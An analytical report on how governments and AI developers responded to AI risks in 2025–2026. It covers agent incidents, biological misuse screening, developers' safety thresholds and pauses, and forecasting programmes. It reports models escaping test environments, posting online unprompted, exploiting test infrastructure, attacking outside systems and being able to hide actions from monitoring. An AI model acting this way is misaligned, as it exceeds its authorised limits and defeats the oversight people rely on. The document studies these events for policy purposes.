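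For the Australian government this was a Type A failure, since it had no warning to act on until September. A rule requiring companies to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it would have saved about 26 of the 88 days, but would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so better monitoring by both the company and the agency could have saved more time than the rule.

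OpenAI found the Medicare case while searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says the search goes back to November 2025. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The search also covers runs in which nothing went wrong, so if OpenAI published the totals, outsiders could estimate how often an early sign of misbehaviour leads to harm.

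### Biological misuse and synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Many screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The US government had recommended voluntary screening since 2010.

In June 2023 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had told them, among other things, which DNA suppliers were unlikely to screen orders. The researchers recommended universal screening. A separate test, which an MIT group described in 2024 and which did not involve AI, showed that existing screening was weak, as 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

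The first official response came quickly, on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told officials to write screening standards. The White House published them in April 2024, and from April 2025 researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that followed them. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the standards within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration still supported the condition on federal funding. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same condition and for enforcing it instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening a legal duty for suppliers.

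Other governments have also moved slowly. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would require sellers to screen, but it has no force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

The American case is a Type B failure. Two administrations received the warning and agreed on the remedy, but their decisions did not lead to a working defence. The rule rested on an executive order, so a change of government was enough to interrupt it.

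Private companies responded better to a narrower warning. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign the proteins of known toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. They privately told the software's makers and government officials, and the makers improved their products before the researchers published in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software still missed about 3 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The warning succeeded because it went to a few firms that could fix the flaw themselves, at modest cost and without a new law.

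Evidence about how much AI helps beginners remains mixed. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The randomised trial of 153 beginners found no such advantage in completing laboratory tasks. The two results are compatible, since a good written plan does not supply practical skill. The difference matters much more to a developer deciding whether to withhold a model than to a government deciding whether to require screening, which costs little and also stops people who have never used AI.

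### Lags between warning, action and event

The table gives one date for each stage and, in brackets, the time since the first specific warning.

| | AI-aided cyber attack | Agents outside their limits | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specific warning | January 2024: NCSC assessment | 7 April 2026: Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview | June 2023: MIT exercise |
| First official acknowledgement | January 2024 (none) | 3 August 2026: letters from US officials (4 months) | October 2023: executive order (5 months) |
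| First binding or funded action | April 2026: Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to defenders (26 months) | Late August 2026: Alabama subpoena (4½ months) | April 2024: US screening standards, later sent back for revision (11 months) |
| First serious event | September 2025: Chinese espionage campaign (20 months) | July 2026: Hugging Face attack (3 months) | None publicly known |

A "specific" warning is one that names a mechanism or gives a period, which excludes decades of general concern about AI. For cyber attacks, the NCSC's forecast qualifies because it covers a two-year period. The NCSC is part of the government, so the warning and the acknowledgement have the same date. The first action is the least certain entry. In August 2023 the US Defense Department's research agency announced a funded contest for AI that finds and repairs software flaws, but the table leaves it out because it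 was a research project, not a defence in use. Counting it would put the first action five months before the warning. The date given for the espionage campaign is when Anthropic detected it, two months before the public knew.

For AI agents, the lags are counted from Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview had escaped its test environment and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. OpenAI had described a milder case in September 2024, when its o1 model got around a broken test by using part of the testing system that should have been closed to it. Counting from that date would lengthen every lag by 19 months. The Hugging Face incident is treated as the first serious event because of its scale, although the Medicare breach happened earlier. The subpoena required OpenAI to hand over information but did not restrict its agents.

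The lags therefore depend heavily on which dates are chosen, so comparing them across threats to the nearest month would be pointless. The order of events is more informative. On these dates, serious events involving cyber attacks and agents came before the first binding or funded action. In biology, governments acted first, and the later delay came from a decision to rewrite the rule.

### Government responses since August 2026

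On 3 August the leaders of a House of Representatives subcommittee on cyber security asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In their letter, they called the attack "unprecedented and alarming" and cited news reports of earlier warning signs inside OpenAI. Alabama issued its subpoena three weeks later, and the EU's AI Office sent its requests for information at about the same time.

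Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until 2025, compared these incidents with the warnings before 11 September 2001. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposed a weekly council where AI companies and security officials would assess incidents and near misses together. The council would report to one White House official with authority to order tests or an emergency response. This would give someone clear responsibility for following up a warning, which the 9/11 Commission found had been lacking in 2001. But the council could discuss only what companies brought to it. The sightings at OpenAI in May had not reached the company's security leaders, so they probably would not have reached the council.

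The White House chose a weaker, voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, signatories agree to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. A competent auditor might check whether reports like those from May reach the people who can stop a test. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores its auditor would risk only its reputation.

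On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case and accepted all of them, but kept the review's findings secret. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Some of the recommendations commit the government to very little. The one on incident reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" making it mandatory. Legislation is due in 2027, and no new Australian law had resulted from the case by early December.

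A national rule would also leave gaps, because the company, the victim and the investigators may be in different countries. The World Internet Conference found that sharing information about AI risks across borders and holding joint exercises were among the clearest weaknesses in the countries it examined.

### Do incidents bring action?

Digital Spirits argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and that officials had ignored nearly all the earlier incidents. Besides the Chinese campaign and Mythos Preview, the essay lists an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. It also describes a ransomware group that security researchers reported on 1 July and that seemed to run whole attacks with AI. The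 amount of harm does not explain which incidents got attention, since the Mexican thefts did far more damage than the Medicare breach.

The essay suggests that the July incidents attracted attention because the AI companies stressed their importance. Anthropic had put its account of Mythos Preview's escape in a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security firms. But the Chinese campaign does not fit this explanation, because Anthropic announced it prominently, newspapers put it on their front pages, and Congress still did little.

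Another difference is that in July officials could hold somebody responsible. They could summon OpenAI's chief executive or subpoena the company, but could do neither to a Chinese hacking group. The agents had also acted without a human attacker, which made it harder to treat the case as ordinary crime. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, suggesting that the problem was not confined to one company. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor mattered.

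Digital Spirits published its essay in early August, before most of the official responses. Since then, the opposite view, that incidents bring action, has gained support. US officials wrote to OpenAI 13 days after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Australia accepted its review's recommendations within seven weeks of announcing the Medicare breach. But nearly all the early steps either used powers that officials already had or committed them only to future plans. New duties with penalties need legislation, and it is too early to know whether attention will last until parliaments vote on them.

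Whether the responses were adequate also depends on which threat people see in the incidents. Someone who fears more break-ins can reasonably regard better monitoring, faster reporting and AI-assisted repairs as progress. Someone who fears that companies will lose control of much more capable systems would say that those measures treat the symptoms and do not slow development, and might count even a well-enforced reporting law as a Type B failure.

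The biological case shows that governments can act without an incident, since Biden's order came before any known AI-aided attack. It also suggests that action taken without one is easier to undo, because there were no victims or angry voters to oppose Trump when he revoked the order. Waiting for an incident would be a particularly poor plan for this threat. AI companies could trace the break-ins of 2026 through their own records, but investigators might never establish whether the person behind an epidemic had used AI. The first clear event could also be an epidemic so large that governments would have to respond to it before they could consider its cause.

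## What AI developers did when their own thresholds were reached

An if-then commitment is a promise by a developer or government to apply stated safeguards or limits if an AI system reaches a stated capability. It works like the trigger plans that aid agencies use for floods, and nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive. Since May 2025, several models have reached or approached such capability thresholds, so we can now compare what developers promised with what they did.

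### What the developers promised

According to Mengesha and colleagues, researchers first proposed if-then commitments for nation states, but companies adopted them sooner. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The table simplifies the three frameworks as they stood in mid-2025.

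| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, each requiring a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL) | "High" and "Critical" | Critical Capability Levels, with an earlier alert |
| Promise | Stricter safeguards, and a pause if they are not ready | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A response plan after an alert, and safeguards before release |
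| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety councils |

Each company tests its own models and decides whether they have reached a threshold, and none of the frameworks lets an outsider overrule that decision. The company can also rewrite its framework. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

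### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's "High" ratings

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The safeguards were meant for models that could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, tests by experts, and virology tasks. After these evaluations, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It added filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

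This was what Anthropic had promised, except that it had narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That may be right, but the timing left outsiders unable to tell whether the company could have met the earlier standard.

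OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having High capability in biology as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same in cyber security for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

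In all three cases, the developer was uncertain and chose the stricter category. It also had safeguards ready, so it did not have to give up the release. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could apply ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. These cases are good evidence that developers keep their promises when safeguards are ready and the cost is reasonable, but they do not show what developers do when a promise requires a long delay.

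### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Early versions of Anthropic's policy included a pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge also covered deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026.

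Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, government action had been slower than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

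Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be less safe. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

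The new policy promises a delay in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Promise about delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
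| A close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards | None |

Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in a close race, where Anthropic's policy does not commit it to anything. In later versions, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard this as a broken promise, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. In a second post, he objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

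Anthropic's argument about rivals is partly convincing, because a pause by one company prevents little harm if another builds the same model a few months later. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic had since changed its forecast of what governments and rivals would do. It acknowledges in the 2026 policy that the situation described there, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

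Revising a promise openly beforehand is better than breaking it when the threshold is reached. Anthropic says it could have kept the old policy by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, which would have been less honest. But a promise offers others little protection if the company can withdraw it when keeping it looks likely to become difficult. A government planning its own defences should assume that a voluntary pause may not happen.

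### A reworded threshold for new weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In February 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. On 26 May, Anthropic changed this to models that could replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team would no longer need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model must now do more to reach the threshold, but the weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

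Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the report released with them, concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the February wording about significant help, but the February threshold also required a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the change of wording altered the result.

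Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections as Opus 5. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the company's case rested mostly on sessions in which people worked with the model and found its judgement, ideas or technical guidance inadequate. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May. Sessions with experts may be the best available evidence, but other researchers cannot easily repeat them.

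If Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-2, it would now have to do less than its old pledge might have required. It would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and share policy proposals with governments. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic therefore has less reason to avoid such a finding, but the public would also gain less from it.

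Changes to the threshold for automated AI research may matter more, because that threshold determines which models count as "highly capable" and so when the promises of delay apply. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

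### Astra reaches "Critical"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's Critical level in cyber security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access.

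On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* describes plans to restrict access at first and to shut down agents automatically. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests.

The framework's 2025 text told OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI began tightening security while developing Astra and stopped the work that fell short, so it can argue that it complied. But on 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds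 that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI was still revising its rules for dangerous models while it held one that might already be Critical. Anthropic had likewise left its later safety levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

The threshold still had some effect. OpenAI restricted work on Astra almost four weeks before the release and before anyone had used the model in an attack. The company says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

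### Were the 2026 pauses triggered or improvised?

Developers paused several kinds of work in 2026. Some pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.

| When | What stopped | Main cause | Written trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI's research runs in which advanced models could execute code | Attack on Hugging Face | No |
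| From early August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Astra might be Critical | Yes, but with new requirements |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Both of the above | Partly |
| Announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments at Anthropic, for several weeks | Followed break-ins by its own models | None known |
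| Late September to 1 October | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model gained internet access through a configuration error | No |
| Reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Probably not |

The causes of the August pause are hard to separate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links it to both the break-in and the evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI said that its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. The published thresholds also fit Astra poorly, because they concern what a model can do rather than how reliably it obeys its limits. OpenAI seems to have shelved Astra based on its judgement of test results, but it still acted before the public had the model, unlike in the pauses that followed break-ins.

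These pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes slow down for safety. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. But most of the pauses began only after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

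During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

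A written rule could have set when such a pause would start and end. For example, OpenAI could have promised to stop all similar tests if an agent reached the internet without permission, and to resume them only after an outside group had confirmed the fix. Its agents reached the internet without permission in late May, so the rule would have stopped the tests about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It might also have stopped many harmless tests, and staff would then have pressed for exceptions. A short automatic pause, extended if investigators found a real escape, would make false alarms less disruptive.

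### Why the promises are hard to keep

Economists call one part of the problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due. Suppose a developer has promised to pause, and pausing would cost it 300 units in lost business but prevent expected harm of 50 units to itself and 1,000 units to everyone else. Keeping the promise would cost the developer a net 250 units, while breaking it would cost 150 in lost trust. The developer therefore breaks the promise, although society as a whole, including the developer, would have gained 750 units from the pause.

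Rivals make this worse, because much of the 300 units may be business lost to companies that did not pause. Anthropic argues that if those companies then build an equally dangerous model, the pause may also save other people far less than 1,000 units. Mengesha adds that companies resist precise triggers because vague ones give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can avoid a promise without openly breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It sensibly wrote the kind of risk report required for a model that had crossed the threshold, but other developers might use the same uncertainty to justify doing nothing.

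Developers can have reasons to revise a policy other than avoiding a burden. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had completed a set of tests three days late, and its next policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed, poorer tests. That is plausible, but a company that merely found the tests inconvenient would say the same, and an outsider would need more evidence to tell which was true.

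### Verification, penalties and matching promises

In the example above, a penalty of more than 100 units would make the developer keep its promise if outsiders could always prove that its model had crossed the threshold. If they could prove it only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 200, so better verification allows smaller penalties. If every rival paused too, and the cost of pausing fell from 300 units to 120, the developer would need no penalty, because it would lose only 70 by keeping its promise and 150 by breaking it.

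Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviewers who can see almost all of a risk report and publish their disagreements, but cannot stop a release. The review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

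In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would be more useful if they could see test results before executives decided what the results meant.

Penalties already exist in a limited form. Zhang and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. But developers choose what to promise and may change it later, so the law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A legal minimum for the thresholds and safeguards would remove that incentive. The EU's code of practice comes closer to such a minimum, since it commits developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass their highest level. Officials can use those estimates to prepare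 their response.

A rule that companies must wait six months before weakening a safeguard would also help. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. A six-month wait would prevent a company from relaxing a standard days before releasing the model that had to meet it. Changes that strengthen safeguards would have to be exempt.

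Promises that depend on what rivals do can also lower standards. Mengesha points out that an earlier Anthropic policy allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of the company's commitments. Under a better arrangement, each company's obligation to pause would take effect once outsiders had confirmed that its main rivals had accepted the same obligation. No company would then have to pause alone, though one large rival could still block the arrangement by refusing to join.

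For that reason, companies have begun to ask governments to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and monitor what they do. It made detailed proposals on cyber security, but said that proposals on the pace of development would follow "soon".

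## What forecasting programmes have changed, and where the next dollar does more

Governments and philanthropists have spent large sums on threat forecasting, and researchers have published plenty of evidence that the resulting programmes improved accuracy. A planner deciding where to put the next dollar also needs to know who used the forecasts and what they did differently because of them.

### Government forecasting platforms

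*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 forecasting programmes that US defence and intelligence agencies have started since 1994. By 2022 all but two had ended. One of those that ended, a 2003 prediction market on political and military events, closed within the year after an outcry about people betting on national security. Most of the others were fixed-term research projects, so their ending does not mean they failed. But agencies rarely took over the methods once the research money ran out.

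The best-documented case is the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified network in 2010. Officials traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test, and the market price served as the estimated probability. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council agreed to run the market, then handed it back to IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and funding ended in 2020.

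From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also paid for a tournament in which research teams competed to combine the forecasts of many volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament and outperformed the prediction market. It identified the most accurate volunteers and gave their forecasts more weight. Intelligence analysts received the project's training materials, but none of the 25 officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the tournament's forecasts into a finished report.

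IARPA had set the teams a target for accuracy but none for the use of their forecasts. *ACE Forecasting*, an official case study of the tournament, reports that the goal was to beat existing methods by more than 50 per cent and that the winner beat them by more than 70 per cent. For a later programme that combined human and machine forecasts, IARPA lists a 10 per cent gain in accuracy, new platforms, training materials and research on trust. An agency can achieve all of these without anyone using a forecast to make a decision.

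Only some of the costs are public. In 2018 IARPA awarded Raytheon BBN a $14.5 million contract for work on predictive analytics, according to Intelligence Community News. Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019) reports $250,000 in prizes for a later contest. Neither figure includes the time that thousands of officials spent making forecasts.

The British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) counted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries in the first year, about 200 of whom took part each month. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American platform that had begun comparing its forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar's on science and technology questions. Ciocca and colleagues suggested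 Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people took part. High participation is evidence that officials were willing to make forecasts, but not that ministers used them.

Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' explanations for the American failure into five groups. Sixty per cent of interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, such as no office being responsible for using the forecasts, or analysts fearing a record of their mistakes. Fifty-six per cent cited decision makers' lack of interest, and 48 per cent said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent thought the platforms were too hard to use, and the same share thought their methods were too obscure. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 per cent.

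These percentages are rough, because the interviewers found most of their subjects through contacts in forecasting and the figures come from answers to a question about how to make new programmes permanent. Still, the remedies the interviewees proposed had little to do with accuracy. Many wanted a senior official to champion the forecasts, and 60 per cent wanted to require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them.

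### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026 a critic who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold urged philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to give money where it does the most good, to stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute, without demonstrably improving any decisions. He pointed out that donors to other causes can count the hens no longer kept in cages or the lives saved by malaria nets.

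The institute's chief executive replied that its forecasts had informed AI developers' policies on dangerous capabilities and that it had advised senior US national security officials. He said he could not publish most of the details. In one example that is partly public, participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon master most existing tests. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, later cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better tests. The chief executive thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to trace, than with charities that distribute bed nets. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of his hopes.

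The critic makes a good case that years of funding have produced little public evidence of benefit. He cannot show that there was no benefit, because useful advice to a national security official might never become public. His $100 million figure is also his own estimate, not an audited total.

The chief executive can show that people read and cited the institute's work and that it helped start one grant programme, but he cannot show publicly that any decision was better as a result. Another participant in the debate objected that forecasts which played down the danger from AI might have made developers' policies worse, so evidence of influence alone does not answer the critic. The institute has shown its confidential examples to its funders, but they too have an interest in concluding that they spent their money well.

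An independent reviewer could settle more of this without publishing secrets. The reviewer would draw a random sample of the institute's confidential projects, so that the institute could not offer only its best ones, and ask each decision maker what they would have done without the forecast. The reviewer could then publish how many decisions changed and how many of those changes looked sensible on the evidence at the time.

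### Why decision makers ignore forecasts

A former senior adviser at the British Treasury, who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, says officials often do not know which risks they should be thinking about, so a precise answer to a question they never asked is of little use. He says a minister's office is likely to send back a memo with a bare percentage in it as too technical, and that he worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. He adds that the British government has since closed its internal forecasting market, by which he apparently means Cosmic Bazaar.

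He thinks numbers help most during a discussion, when two advisers who have both said "likely" discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. They then have to explain their reasons, which can improve the advice even if the minister never sees a probability.

Most of the officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they preferred percentages to words. The two accounts are compatible, because many of the interviewees already knew about forecasting, and analysts have more time for numbers than ministers do. The practitioner also has a stake in the argument. He complains that funders paid for platforms and research reports while he could not raise money for workshops wanted by the team responsible for training 50,000 British officials.

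The Swift Centre has tried a cheaper way to make forecasts useful. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition based on the centre's forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template similar to the briefs British officials send to political leaders. The competition briefs were meant for an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. A competition can produce better briefs, but only a trial with real officials would show whether officials act on them.

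### Spending on the ability to respond

Britain's preparations for severe space weather show how far the response to a threat can lag behind the forecasting. Solar storms can damage power grids and satellites, and in 2014 the national weather service, the Met Office, opened a centre that watches for them day and night. UKRI's *SWIMMR Evaluation Final Report* (2026) describes a further £20 million programme to improve the forecasts, which ran from 2020 to 2025. The government published a preparedness strategy in 2021 and was still gathering evidence for the next one in March 2026, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending. The department that coordinates the work formally took on that role only in December 2025, 11 years after the centre opened, according to the NAO's *Government has more to do to boost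 the UK's resilience*.

The forecasts were still useful in the meantime, because a grid operator that receives an alert can shut down vulnerable transformers without waiting for a ministry. But a plan that covers several industries needs somebody in charge.

Money for response can pay for spare staff and equipment, drafting legal powers, and exercises that reveal what is missing. These can help even against threats nobody predicted, as South Korea's laboratories did when a new coronavirus appeared. Barnett and Scher (2025) make an ambitious version of this argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before agreeing whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt AI could cause human extinction should want this, because it would also help against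 terrorism and other threats.

Governments that built the power to stop AI development in advance could act sooner if they later decided to. But a government could also misuse that power, and countries might take years to agree on how to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher's sense of urgency also rests on a forecast that the present course will probably end in catastrophe.

A less drastic approach is capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades. They ask what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, rather than ranking threats by likelihood. For example, they would ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers tomorrow, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. According to Mengesha and colleagues, British risk assessments exclude emerging risks more than two years away,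 so they can miss such cases.

Mengesha and colleagues tested the approach on AI in a pilot in August 2026. They collected scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. Within each category, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, for instance in whether anyone intended the harm. They listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model.

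For each capability in each scenario, the raters asked whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could provide it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can apply its own priorities to the ratings, for example by choosing the capabilities that help in the most scenarios or those that protect against the worst ones.

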